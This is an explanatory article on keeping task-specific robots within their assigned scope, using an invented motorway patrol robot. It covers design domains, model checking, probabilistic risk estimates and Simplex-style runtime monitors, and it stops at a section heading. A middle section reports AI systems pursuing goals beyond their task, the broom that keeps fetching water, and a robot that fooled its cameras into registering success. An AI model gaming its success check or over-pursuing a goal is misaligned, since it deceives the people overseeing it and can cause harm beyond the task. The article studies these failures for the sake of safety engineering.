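# Keeping task-specific robots within their assigned work in medicine, road patrol, construction and infrastructure

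## Task limits and the terms used to describe them

A task-specific robot is one that an organisation deploys for a stated job, in a stated place, with a stated amount of human supervision. For example, a hospital may use one to prepare bone for a hip implant, and a highway agency may use one to drive along a closed lane and look for broken-down cars. The robot's limits come from the manufacturer, which declares what it built the robot for; from a regulator, which may have assessed it for that purpose; and from the organisation that runs it, which adds its own rules. Keeping the robot within those limits depends on both engineering and how people behave around it.

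Most of what hospitals call robotic surgery is remote control, in which the surgeon moves a handle and the instrument follows. The review *Surgery 4.0* describes more autonomous machines that follow programmed sequences while a clinician supervises: lasers that reshape the cornea, robots that mill bone and machines that aim radiation at a target in the brain. Autonomous work on soft tissue, such as suturing, remains largely in academic research, according to *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (2026). On the roads, police forces and traffic agencies use robots that film, warn and signal to drivers. Construction firms run driverless excavators and rollers, and smaller machines that drill ceilings or mark out floors. Owners of bridges, pipes and tunnels send in crawlers, drones and four-legged robots with cameras and gauges.

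### Scope, and an invented motorway robot

A robot's scope is the full set of limits on its assigned task. It has six parts: the actions the robot may take, the places where it may work, the conditions it may work in (light, weather, traffic), the people it may affect, the data it may collect and keep, and the authority it holds over anyone. A scope violation occurs when a robot acts outside its scope or when people use it outside its scope.

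Even a robot with one job needs more than a short label to describe its limits. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety methods for robots that run on learned models, rejects labels such as "indoor operation" because they leave out things that change the risk, such as the tool, the load and the distance to people. The survey ties any claim about a robot to one software version, one body, one task and one environment, along with the robot's authority and the evidence for the claim.

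Later calculations use an invented example. A highway agency runs a wheeled robot that patrols 2 km of closed motorway hard shoulder, in daylight, at up to 5 m/s. It makes 10,000 missions a year, or about 27 a day. It reports stopped vehicles, gives no orders and keeps number plates for 24 hours. If a mission is one pass along the 2 km, it lasts at least 400 seconds, and the robot drives 20,000 km a year over at least 1,100 hours. The agency's scope table might look like this.

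| Part of scope | Limit (invented) | What a machine can check | What needs human judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Drive at up to 5 m/s; report stopped vehicles | Speed; the type of each command | Whether an odd manoeuvre, such as circling a car, still counts as patrol |
| Places | 2 km of closed hard shoulder | Position against a stored map | Whether the closure is really in force |
| Conditions | Daylight | Light level | Whether glare or smoke spoils the view |
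| People | Drivers, passengers and road workers near the robot; no physical contact | Distance to anyone the sensors detect | Whether someone is hurt, frightened or in need of privacy |
| Data | Number plates, for 24 hours | Age of each stored plate | Whether a person who looks up a plate has a proper reason |
| Authority | None; the robot gives no orders | Messages and signals that it sends | Whether drivers take its presence for an order |

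The third column works only if someone has turned its words into numbers. *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020), a specification for automated vehicles from the British standards body BSI, defines day as more than 2,000 lux, night as less than 1 lux, and everything between as low ambient light. BSI withdrew that edition in March 2025 and reissued it as guidance for the international standard that grew out of it (BSI, 2025). A well-lit office has only a few hundred lux, so a robot restricted to "daylight" under this definition would have to stop in the evening while people could still see well. A dark enough storm cloud would stop it at noon. The agency might choose a lower number, but it would then need its own evidence that the cameras still find a stopped car at that light level.

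Rain does not appear in the table. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025), which extends these methods from cars to farm machines, distinguishes restrictive definitions, which forbid any unlisted condition, from permissive ones, which allow it. The invented agency treats its table as restrictive, so the robot stays in when it rains. If the agency later wants patrols in drizzle, it has to specify how much rain is allowed. The British specification includes a sample definition for a vehicle trial in a London park that permits up to 10 mm of rain an hour and wind up to 15 m/s.

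BSI also points out that a table is easy to fill in but bad at recording how one limit depends on another. For example, an automated car might have a lower top speed in rain than on a dry road. Such a rule needs a sentence or a line of code beside the table.

The entries in the fourth column call for a person with the time and information to judge them, and better sensors will not change that. A satellite receiver can place the robot on the hard shoulder to within a metre or so, but it cannot detect whether a road crew reopened the shoulder an hour ago. A reviewer can use the clock on a stored number plate to check that the system deleted it on time, but not to learn why an officer looked at it in the twenty-third hour.

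### Terms from law and engineering

Intended use is the purpose for which a manufacturer offers a device and a regulator has assessed it. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), the European Union machinery law that applies from 20 January 2027, defines it as use in line with the manufacturer's instructions. Manufacturers must also design for "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use that departs from the instructions in ways that ordinary human behaviour makes easy to predict. In American medical device law, intended use depends on the intent of whoever is legally responsible for the label. Under the eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), advertising, design or the circumstances of sale can show that intent, but a firm does not take on a new intended use merely because it knows that clinicians use its approved device in another way. A hospital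 can therefore use a robot outside its intended use without changing that intended use.

The operator is the organisation that deploys the robot and is responsible for its use, such as a hospital, a police force or a highway agency. European machinery law uses the same word for the people who install, run, clean or repair a machine, which causes confusion when a contract mixes the two meanings. The supervisor is the person who watches or directs the robot while it works. Under the European law, the remote supervisor of an autonomous mobile machine can only stop it, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. The machine must not run when the supervisory function is off. The law does not cover machinery specially designed for police purposes, so a force that buys a purpose-built patrol robot cannot assume that it was designed to follow these rules.

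An operational design domain is the set of conditions under which an automated system is designed to work. The idea comes from driverless cars. The conditions include weather, geography, time of day and features of the road or traffic, according to SAE J3016, the standard vocabulary for driving automation, as quoted in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026). A draft international standard, ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022), distinguishes these design conditions from those the vehicle may meet where it is deployed and from those it is meeting at a given moment. According to the draft, no definition will cover everything in the real place, but the boundary should be objective and the vehicle should carry out a fallback manoeuvre when it reaches it.

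For the motorway robot, this definition covers places, conditions and speed well, but it covers people only as traffic. It does not specify how long the robot may keep a number plate record or whom it may give orders to. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* identifies a similar gap for robots with arms, whose limits must also describe tools, contact and the meaning of the task. *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (2025) proposes adding a list of goals that a vehicle may trade against each other without asking, such as travel time against emissions. It also proposes setting conditions for entering the domain, staying in it and leaving it, at which point control can pass to a person. The definition would then cover some of what the vehicle may decide for itself, but data would still need a separate rule.

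The boundary of an operational design domain is also a poor indicator of danger. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) explains that a system outside it may perform worse without anyone coming to harm. A harder problem, according to the same paper, is that defining the domain requires engineers to write down the full range of conditions, and they often use learned components precisely because they cannot do this.

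A level of autonomy describes how a robot and a person divide the deciding and acting. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, use a scale from 1 (continuous control by the surgeon) to 5 (full autonomy). A level 2 robot carries out preset actions, and a level 3 robot can also draw up a plan for the individual patient. They rate TSolution One, which plans the cut and then mills the bone while the surgeon watches, at level 3. *Surgery 4.0* rates autonomous bone milling at level 4, so an operator who reads "level 3" in a brochure needs to know which scale it refers to.

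The medical technical report IEC/TR 60601-4-1 gives a more useful breakdown of autonomy, into four functions: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. *How can reasoning capability empower the AI copilot robot in endoscopic surgery* (2026) applies this breakdown to a proposed surgical assistant, in which the surgeon selects the task and the robot chooses only among small movements within limits approved beforehand. The *Final Report for the Workshop on Robotics & AI in Medicine* (2026) similarly names constrained subtasks under a surgeon's supervision as the most realistic model for the near future. None of these grades measures scope, so the motorway robot could drive without any help and still have no authority over drivers. They also do not fully measure risk, which, as Lee and colleagues note, depends on the procedure.

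A runtime monitor is a separate component that checks the robot's state or proposed action while the robot is working, and can block the action or stop the robot. On the motorway, it might compare speed and position with the scope table before each command reaches the wheels. It has to act early enough to stop the robot before it crosses into live traffic.

When a robot can no longer work within scope, the monitor should bring it to a safe fallback state. For cars, BSI calls this the minimal risk condition, meaning a stable, stopped vehicle. Stopping usually suits the motorway robot too, but not if it blocks an ambulance that needs the hard shoulder. It suits other robots less well. A machine that freezes while supporting a patient or carrying a load can cause the injury the stop was meant to prevent, so *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists controlled retreat, safe unloading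 and transfer to a person as alternatives. In *ARC*, Eide and Holt (2026) put such steps in a fixed order: the robot secures anything it holds, announces its status, withdraws, notifies the responsible person and waits.

### What a robot can do and what it may do

Some robots stay on task because their capability is narrow. A corneal laser has no wheels or gripper, so it doesn't need a rule to stop it from delivering medicines. A humanoid that carries meal trays in a care home could probably carry medicines too, but it only has permission to carry trays.

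Eide and Holt base their proposal on this distinction. They treat capability as a property of the machine, while permission also depends on the setting, the people in it and the oversight available. They would therefore license one identified robot for one class of task at one site, so a robot with wide freedom in a warehouse might get much less in a care home, even with identical test results. In their example, a care-home resident asks the robot for insulin, and the robot should decline, call a nurse and record the exchange, even if it could fetch the vial. The scheme is a company's proposal that no standards body has adopted. Eide and Holt acknowledge that its numerical thresholds are informed guesses, but the distinction does not depend on them.

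Narrow capabilities and narrow permissions call for different evidence. An inspector can establish much of a narrow capability by looking at the machine, for example by seeing that it has no arm to reach with. For a narrow permission, the inspector needs proof that something enforces it on every mission, including when a sensor fails or a manager is in a hurry. Where there is a choice, operators do better to remove a capability than to forbid its use. Only a rule keeps a motorway robot with a loudspeaker from giving spoken orders, and the agency would hardly need that rule if it bought the robot without a loudspeaker. Physical barriers can similarly limit where a robot goes. In May 2025 Axios' *Why robots need fences* described humanoids that manufacturers tested only inside factory cages.

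Robot foundation models are large trained models that turn images and instructions into actions across many tasks and machines. They make task limits depend more on permission and less on capability. With older industrial robots, a new task usually meant new programming and often a new tool, which gave someone an occasion to ask whether the task was allowed. With a foundation model, a new instruction may be enough. Eide and Holt treat capability as constant from site to site, but it can be constant only between updates, and their own scheme lowers the permitted autonomy of robots that learn on site or from the rest of a fleet. The European Union requires control systems with self-evolving behaviour to be designed so that they do not make a machine act beyond its "defined task and movement space". It is much harder to say how a manufacturer could show this for a model that accepts open-ended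 instructions.

### Three ways a limit fails

Suppose the motorway robot's log shows that it read number plates in a service area past the end of its 2 km stretch. If it drove over the boundary because its positioning drifted, it left its task, and the agency should check its sensors and runtime monitor.

Perhaps the robot's onboard systems all worked, but a police officer looking for a stolen car asked the supervisor to send it in, and it was used for a task other than its own. In that case, a better positioning system would not have prevented the misuse. There needed to be a rule about who may redirect the robot, and someone to enforce it.

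Or perhaps the agency added the service area to the robot's map last spring because patrols there seemed useful, and nobody tested the robot among parked cars and children. This is scope expansion, a widening of the permitted task through an update, a new policy or habit. Expansion can be reasonable, for example extending a patrol from 2 km to 4 km after the robot has done well on the shorter route. It becomes a failure when the task is expanded without evidence that the robot can handle the additional work. It is also the hardest of the three for the organisation to detect, because the runtime monitor checks the robot's position against the new map and registers no violation. The yearly count of scope violations may even fall.

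In the most common American route to market, a manufacturer shows that a new medical device is substantially equivalent to one already sold. Lee and colleagues describe "predicate creep", in which repeated changes in technology from one such clearance to the next lead to a much more complex device. Changes in daily operation can be even smaller. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists changes after which earlier evidence may no longer hold: a retrained model, a replaced sensor, a different tool, new users, or a new policy on authority.

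Machinery law covers only some of these changes. The European Union defines a "substantial modification" as a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not plan, that creates a hazard or increases a risk, and that requires new guards, protective devices or measures for stability or strength. If the agency decides to keep number plates for 30 days instead of 24 hours, the change creates no physical hazard, so the machinery rules would not treat it as a modification, though privacy law may apply. Unless the agency keeps dated versions of its scope table, with a reason and new evidence for each change, an auditor two years later will find a robot that complies with its scope but no record of how the scope grew.

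## Arguments and proofs about robots with a limited task

Engineers usually find it easier to show that a robot is safe when its task is small, partly because they have fewer situations to check. Suppose they describe the motorway robot by its position to the nearest 10 m (200 values), its speed in whole metres per second (6 values, counting zero), whether there is enough light and whether something stands in its way. That gives 200 × 6 × 2 × 2 = 4,800 combinations, which a laptop can check almost instantly. If the agency adds an arm with six joints, and the engineers record only ten positions for each joint, the number rises to 4.8 billion.

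A small task also makes failure easier to recognise. A position log can show whether the robot left its 2 km stretch, but judging whether a household robot was considerate is much harder. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), the report of a workshop of robotics and software verification researchers, gives politely letting people pass "when culturally appropriate" as an example of a property that is hard even to define. It also lists avoiding collisions with pedestrians, so even a robot with a small task faces this difficulty when it works near people.

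A robot with a small task can often do less harm, too. The motorway robot has no arm, so it cannot crush anyone's hand, though it can still hit someone at 5 m/s. But some small tasks are dangerous. For example, a robot that only mills bone for hip implants works close to nerves and blood vessels.

Practice mostly fits the argument. According to *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, most deployed autonomous systems work in bounded places, with restricted contact with people or reduced functions. Engineers often choose these constraints because they make a system feasible to deploy and certify. Some of the workshop's participants scored their case studies by how much each needed checking for properties such as safety, security and fairness. Driverless cars scored high on every property. A firefighting drone and a factory robot scored much lower overall, which the participants attributed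 to constrained surroundings and limited actions. The scores are the participants' own judgements, but they come from people who do this kind of checking.

### Small goals with large side effects

The best-known objection comes from research on AI systems far more capable than today's robots. Researchers there call a system task-directed if it carries out limited jobs on request instead of pursuing open-ended goals. According to Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, a wiki page on the unsolved parts of the idea, such a system might be safer because it can ask its users about an ambiguous instruction, its job has an end, and it needs fewer abilities. The page's running example is a request to paint all cars pink. A system could meet that request by painting everything pink, to be sure of covering every car, or by using poisonous paint because it is cheaper.

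Nate Soares, then director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explained in a talk at Google why a robot with a limited task may keep working after the task appears finished. His example, in MIRI's transcript *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, is the enchanted broom from the film *Fantasia*, which scores 1 if a cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. Extra water can never raise the score above 1, but the broom can never be certain that the cauldron is full. If it always picks the action with the highest expected score, it will prefer a 99.99% chance of a full cauldron to a 99.9% chance, so it keeps fetching water in case there is a leak. Its score includes no penalties to discourage this, although Soares suggests that its owner would count a flooded workshop as −10 and a death as −1,000,000.

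In *Fundamental Difficulties in Aligning Advanced AI*, Soares defines a task as a goal that is bounded in space and time, in how fully anyone can achieve it, and in how much effort achieving it takes. He applies the same definition to a system's subroutines. A robot with a modest overall goal might still contain a component that tries to maximise something else without limit, such as memory efficiency.

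How much this objection matters depends on how a robot chooses its actions. If the agency trained the motorway robot to maximise its chance of detecting every stopped car, the robot might learn to circle back for another look, shine its lamps at drivers or stay out after dusk. A robot programmed to drive the stretch once, report what it detected and return would not do this, because it does not search for ways to raise a score. Bone mills and corneal lasers follow programmed sequences, so the objection is weak for them. It will be stronger if manufacturers replace those sequences with models trained to succeed as often as possible.

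Harmful side effects also occur without any such search. In an example from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room knocks over a vase in its path. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but then has to think of everything else in the room. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli point out in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) that each action can have many effects and that penalising every bad one by name is impractical.

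Some researchers have therefore tried to penalise change in general. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) includes a small simulated world in which the program should reach its goal without pushing a box somewhere it cannot be moved back from. But if designers measure change against a world in which the robot did nothing, the penalty may lead the robot to avoid its job, or to do the job and then undo the result. The motorway robot, for example, might report a stopped car and then cancel the report.

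Turner and colleagues instead penalise a program for changing its ability to reach other, randomly generated goals. Breaking a vase would then bring a penalty if it affected one of those goals, even though nobody had listed vases. In their simulations, a single random goal was enough for the program to finish its task and avoid many side effects. That is encouraging, but the method is still far from something a highway agency could write into a contract for a physical robot.

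A commenter on the Arbital page doubts that side effects need a special solution, because the system could learn to avoid them as it learns the rest of its job, from people who reject plans with large side effects. The reply is that this learning could fail in a way that simple tests might not reveal before the system is in critical use. Both sides accept that how well such learning would work is partly an empirical question. An operator cannot assume the answer for its own robot.

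### What a written task leaves out

Many side effects do not stop a robot from finishing its task. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) states that these side effects are typically hard to identify at design time. They are also hard to find afterwards in a log that records only whether each mission succeeded. A robot's camera may record a scratch that the robot made on a wall without its software marking the scratch as a problem.

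A specification can also describe the wrong thing. A second-hand account in the comments on the Arbital page says that researchers trained a robot to put a block into a slot and to recognise success from camera images. The robot held the block far from the slot, in a position where it looked slotted to the cameras. The researchers apparently fixed this by adding data on the position of the robot's joints. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a more formal project, in which engineers wrote 20 requirements for a robot that grasps space debris, including requirements for the contact point and the force. Tests on physical equipment revealed gaps in requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation.

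Operators can partly protect themselves by listing what the robot may do instead of what it may not. This is similar to the restrictive kind of operational design domain and to what Arbital calls conservative planning, in which a system stays close to plans that people have already approved. If the motorway robot may only drive, stop and report, nobody has to remember to forbid it from towing a car. But a list of actions does not cover their effects. Drivers may brake to stare at a robot that is doing exactly what it should, and the agency would learn of this only by watching the traffic.

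### General abilities in a narrow job

A robot is harder to limit when its manufacturer has built a narrow product around a general model. Yudkowsky argues in *Limited AGI* (2017) that a general AI would not have one handmade module for thinking about cars and another for planes, so its designers could not simply set the two at different levels of ability. He was writing about hypothetical systems, but robot foundation models now raise the same problem on a smaller scale. A robot sold to a hospital only to deliver linen might run a model that could also open drawers and follow spoken requests from visitors.

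The manufacturer can put a narrow check between the general model and the motors. One version is a "shield", which provably keeps a learning system within rules written in formal logic, both in training and in use. According to *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, researchers still struggle to apply shields to large systems and to describe the surroundings in a form that is both correct and useful. A check on motor commands can limit speed, position and force, but it cannot stop a model that reads number plates from recognising faces in the same images. To limit that, the agency would have to control what the camera records and what data leaves the robot.

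In Sanctuary AI's *The Case for General-Purpose Robots Over Special-Purpose Robots*, the company's co-founder Geordie Rose argues against narrow robots by comparing robots to computers. Some early computers did only one job, such as calculating the paths of bombs. General processors were worse at any single calculation but replaced them because people wanted machines that could do many things. Rose has a commercial interest in this argument because his company was founded to build general-purpose robots. He also concedes that a special-purpose machine will do better at any specific problem and can work in a place that people have arranged to suit it, so a hospital with one well-defined problem could accept his argument and still buy a narrow robot.

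Researchers give a stronger reason to want some generality, which is that robots encounter situations their task descriptions do not cover. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* lists adaptability and the ability to interpret uncertain situations among the capabilities an autonomous system should have, and warns of a gap between working under constraints and coping with the full complexity of real places. If the motorway robot could recognise only vehicles, it might drive into a person lying on the hard shoulder, so a broader model could make it safer. But it would not need broader powers as well. It could recognise a hundred kinds of hazard and still have only two responses, to stop and to call its supervisor. Engineers could then check those responses thoroughly, even if the perception remained hard to verify.

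### How model checking works

Model checking automatically tests a claim against every state that a model can reach. Engineers describe the robot as a finite set of states, with rules for moving between them, and write the claim, called a property, in a formal language. The software starts at the initial state and follows every rule from every state it reaches until it finds no new states. If it reaches a state that breaks the property, it prints the path that led there, called a counterexample.

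For the motorway robot, the engineers might divide the 2 km into 200 cells of 10 m and use cell 201 for anywhere past the end. The robot is either driving, under an order to stop, or stopped, so the model has at most 201 × 3 = 603 states. At 5 m/s the robot crosses a cell in two seconds, and the engineers assume that a stop order takes up to two seconds to work. They then check whether the robot can ever enter cell 201.

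In the engineers' first design, the monitor orders a stop when the robot enters cell 200. The software finds a counterexample in which the robot enters cell 200, the monitor orders the stop, and the robot is still moving when it reaches cell 201 two seconds later. The engineers move the trigger back to cell 199 and run the check again. The robot now stops by the start of cell 200, and the property holds in every reachable state. A road test could easily have missed the fault if the brakes usually worked in one second.

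Engineers also need to specify what must eventually happen, such as the robot completing its patrol. Otherwise a robot that never moved would pass every check. Each property should come from a requirement that people can read. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) demonstrates this with a robot that wanders until it detects dangerous gas, then drops a flag and stops. Each requirement has a matching claim, and each claim has a named verification method, so an auditor can trace a sentence in the specification to the check that supports it.

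Real robots move continuously, and each part that engineers add multiplies the number of states. *Modelling and Model-Checking a ROS2 Multi-Robot System using Timed Rebeca* (Trinh, Sirjani and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems for a group of mobile robots that share a floor. It pairs a model that uses discrete positions and times with matching simulation code in ROS 2, a common framework for robot software. The model checker predicted rare safety problems that ordinary simulation does not always reveal, and repeated simulations confirmed them.

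One of their design rules is that an action should take more than twice as long as the interval between the sensor readings it depends on. If the motorway robot's laser scans ten times a second, an action should last more than 0.2 seconds, in which time the robot can travel a metre. A robot needs more room to stop when it is heavier or faster, but their model simplifies this to a fixed distance. For the motorway robot, that simplification could matter most on a wet road.

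When a system has too many states to explore, engineers can run many random executions of the model and estimate how often the property holds. *AS2FM* (2025) applies this method, called statistical model checking, to robots that use ROS 2. The method produces an estimate rather than the proof that exhaustive checking would give.

### Adding probabilities

Wheels slip and sensors fail, so engineers often need to know how likely a violation is. In probabilistic model checking, they attach a probability to each step in the model. The simplest model is a discrete-time Markov chain, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the present state. Software then calculates the probability of an outcome, such as the robot reaching a forbidden place before the mission ends. A Markov decision process also includes choices, such as which route to take, and the software can find the worst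 result over all choices or the best way to make them.

*Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) surveys 25 years of the method's applications. In one, engineers checked two airbag designs against safety standards and traced the causes of the violations they found. In another, researchers combined pacemaker designs with heart models to calculate how likely the pacemakers were to work correctly. Mobile robots in offices and care homes have used the method in their control software to replan their work as their maps changed.

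*Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* (2025) estimates the probability that a farm robot injures someone with ultraviolet light as it moves between crop rows. The person and the robot each act at their own pace, which is hard to express directly in PRISM, the model checker the researchers used. They generated the PRISM model automatically from a higher-level design, and it was larger than they expected.

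### The nuclear inspection robot

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) applies ordinary and probabilistic model checking to the same robot. In a scenario similar to the motorway patrol, a small wheeled robot visits four points in a fixed order inside a nuclear storage facility, measures radiation at each and sends the readings to a remote station. It must stay out of no-go zones and end the mission early if its battery runs low.

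A separate controller, called a safety wrapper, sits between the commands and the motors and changes the robot's mode according to the radiation reading.

| Radiation | Mode | Speed | Operator's commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Patrol | Full | Accepted |
| Warning | Caution | Reduced | Ignored |
| Critical | Emergency Retrieval | Stopped | Ignored |

To check the logic, the researchers drew the software as state machines in RoboChart, a modelling language for robots, and translated these for a model checker called FDR4. They wrote properties for the order of the waypoints, the change of mode and speed after each reading, the blocking of commands in unsafe modes and the end of the mission on low battery. Another property required the robot to stay in Emergency Retrieval, once there, until the mission ended. The checks showed that the wrapper never gets stuck without a possible next step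 and never responds in two different ways to the same history of events. Because the safety controller has one narrow job, its model was small enough to check completely, with only 209 states and 415 transitions between them, or 624 when the researchers included timing.

To analyze the risks, they built a Markov chain in PRISM. They assumed that each move has a 1% chance of entering a forbidden zone, and that a new reading has a 2% chance of being critical and an 8% chance of being a warning. PRISM could then calculate quantities such as the probability of completing the mission and the expected number of radiation exposures.

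The robot makes at most four moves. If each move has a 1% chance of taking it into a forbidden zone, the chance that it enters one is at most 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%. At 2% per move, the limit would be about 7.8%. The researchers chose the 1% to illustrate the method and did not measure it on a robot, so the calculation does not show how often a real robot would stray.

One of their formulas also shows how easily a specification can differ from what its writers meant. They describe it as a guarantee that critical radiation always triggers Emergency Retrieval, but it requires every mission to eventually reach a state in which radiation is critical and the robot is in that mode. Each reading has a 2% chance of being critical and a mission has at most four readings, so fewer than 8% of missions in their model encounter critical radiation. The formula must therefore be false even if the wrapper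 works perfectly. A better formula would require Emergency Retrieval to follow every critical reading. An operator who receives a list of proved properties should ask someone to compare each formula with its description.

The choice of fallback also needs separate evidence. In Emergency Retrieval, the robot halts and waits for someone to recover it, possibly in the most radioactive part of the building. It also ignores the operator, which blocks reckless commands but also blocks a sensible command to drive clear. FDR4 can establish that the robot stops and stays stopped, but people who know the building have to decide whether it should.

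### When one cause defeats two safeguards

The motorway robot shows how much a risk calculation can depend on a single assumption. Suppose that on 1 mission in 1,000 the robot tries to leave its stretch, and that its monitor misses 1 attempt in 100. If the two failures are independent, the agency should expect this many violations a year:

10,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/100 = 0.1

That is one violation every ten years. Now suppose the robot runs into fog on 1 mission in 10,000. The robot and the monitor use the same camera, so the fog makes the robot lose its position and also blinds the monitor. Each of those missions ends in a violation, which adds 10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 a year. The expected total rises to about 1.1 violations a year, eleven times the first estimate.

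Improving the monitor's accuracy in clear weather would hardly help. If it missed 1 attempt in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100, the total would fall only from 1.1 to about 1.01. Adding a separate sensor that works in fog would help much more. Even if that sensor missed 1 in 10 attempts made in fog, the total would fall to about 0.2. The agency could also keep the robot in whenever there is fog. Its scope table already rules out fog and rain, but someone has to notice the fog before the robot sets out.

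The agency might not discover the problem for some time. If violations occur at random at an average of 1.1 a year, about one year in three will pass without any. Tests in clear weather would not reveal the problem either, because the monitor would catch 99 attempts in 100, as the supplier had promised.

Engineers look for such causes with dependent failure analysis, which examines how a single event could disable several parts at once. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a project on mine-inspection drones that includes this analysis. A nuclear inspection project in the same report requires the safety system to be physically separate from the control system and independent of it. For the motorway robot, a separate computer would not be enough if both computers used the same camera.

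### From the model to the road

A proof by model checking applies to the robot only as far as the model matches the robot and its surroundings. Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues (2025) write in *Alignment Monitoring* that verification results are "only as good as the models themselves". The proof about cell 201 assumes that the robot stops within two seconds. If worn brakes take five, the robot can leave its stretch even though the proof contains no error.

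Researchers narrow the gap between model and robot partly by comparing the model with other evidence. Trinh and colleagues adjusted their model until it behaved like their simulation code in selected scenarios, and when they corrected faults in the code, they changed the model to match. Their robots were simulated, so this did not address differences between simulation and hardware. A project in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* combined formal verification, simulation and experiments with a physical robot that hands a table leg to a person, and used the results of each method to improve the others.

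Kwiatkowska and colleagues also describe models for cases where engineers do not know a probability exactly, and methods that calculate how much an unknown value affects the result. In the nuclear example, if the chance of straying on each move is anywhere between 0.5% and 2%, the upper limit for the mission is between about 2% and 8%. This range is less precise than a single figure, but the operator can see from it which quantity to measure. Their survey also includes work that adds the errors of learned perception to the model of the whole system.

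Henzinger and colleagues keep testing the model while the robot works, by comparing each prediction with what happens next and keeping a running score. One of their scores, the Brier score, runs from 0 to 2, with lower scores being better. Suppose the model gives the motorway robot a 1% chance of drifting at each step. If that is correct, the average score will be about 0.02. If the robot actually drifts in 5% of steps, the average will rise to about 0.1, and the agency may notice that the model is wrong before the robot leaves its stretch. The method also gives a range of likely values for the true score, so that a few unlucky steps are not mistaken for proof of a bad model. The researchers tested it on standard benchmark models and toy examples. It assumes that the monitor can observe the system's full state, which fog would prevent on the motorway.

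Some robots run a model checker themselves, using fresh sensor data to plan their next few moves. In *Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning* (2025), low-powered robots using this method avoided obstacles reliably and did not get trapped in dead ends, which could happen when planning only one step at a time. The result holds when sensor errors stay within a known limit and the surroundings do not move, so it does not cover a hard shoulder beside moving lorries.

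None of these methods protects an operator that changes the task but keeps the old proof. Suppose the software reads the permitted area from a map, and someone adds the service area to it. The proof that the robot never leaves the permitted area may still hold, even though the engineers never modelled what the robot would meet in the service area. The agency should tie each proof to a specific map and software version, write out its assumptions, and repeat the check when any of these changes. Software can automate part of this, but a person still has to check whether the old assumptions hold in the new area.

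## Monitors that stop a robot at its limits

Operators also need runtime monitors, because the assumptions behind a proof can fail while the robot is working. One long-established design puts two controllers in the robot and a switch between them.

### Two controllers and a switch

Engineers call this design the Simplex architecture. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues describe its three parts in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). A high-performance controller, often a neural network, does the job well but has no guarantee of safety. A simple safe controller may do little more than slow the robot down or halt it. A monitor selects which controller drives the motors. Engineers first used the design to try out new controllers on safety-critical machines.

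The safe controller only has to be simple and verified enough to keep the robot safe or return it to safety, according to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026). It doesn't have to be able to do the robot's job. On the motorway, a neural network might steer around debris, whereas the safe controller might only brake in a straight line. Engineers can analyse straight-line braking thoroughly, so they no longer need to prove that the network is safe. A second copy of the network would be a poor backup because it would have the same design faults. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends using a different algorithm or kind of sensor for the backup, and extends the design from steering and braking to perception.

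Deciding when to switch is difficult, because if the monitor waits until the robot reaches its limit, the safe controller takes over too late. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, let the unproven controller continue only while the safe one could still recover. They tested this on a wheeled robot designed for city deliveries, with a top speed of 1.5 m/s, that had to stay within 1 m of its path. Before the tests, they calculated the positions and headings from which the safe controller could bring the robot back without breaking the limit. Every 0.05 seconds, the monitor predicted where the next command would take the robot, and switched to the safe controller if the result fell outside that set.

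The researchers first simulated the robot with the same equations from their calculation, and predicting one step ahead was enough. In each of 4,000 runs they reversed the robot's steering for three seconds, and it never strayed more than 0.98 m. On the real robot, the same one-step prediction let it stray more than 11 m. The equations left out effects such as wheel slip and the delay before the motors respond.

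| How far ahead the monitor looked | Largest deviation on the real robot's circular test tracks |
|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 s | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 0.68 m |

In a more realistic simulation, with wheel slip and noisy sensors, a look-ahead of half a second had seemed to be enough. On the real robot, it failed in three interventions, all when the monitor could choose between two safe controllers. The researchers then used a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds to supervise a neural network trained to imitate a human driver. In three runs on an urban test track, the robot stayed within 0.42 m of its path. Three runs are few, and the researchers set the look-ahead through hardware trials instead of deriving it from the proof. An operator that changes the tyres or adds a heavy load would probably need to repeat those trials.

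Separate controllers can also fail together. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) warns that splitting the software in two does not establish independence, and that engineers must also examine shared sensors, power, processors and timing. Nesti and colleagues ran their two controllers in isolated partitions of one circuit board, so an attack on the neural network's half could not reach the monitor. But both halves used distances from the same laser scanner, so dirt on the scanner could mislead both, much as fog obscured the camera shared by the motorway robot and its monitor.

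### Limits of place and speed

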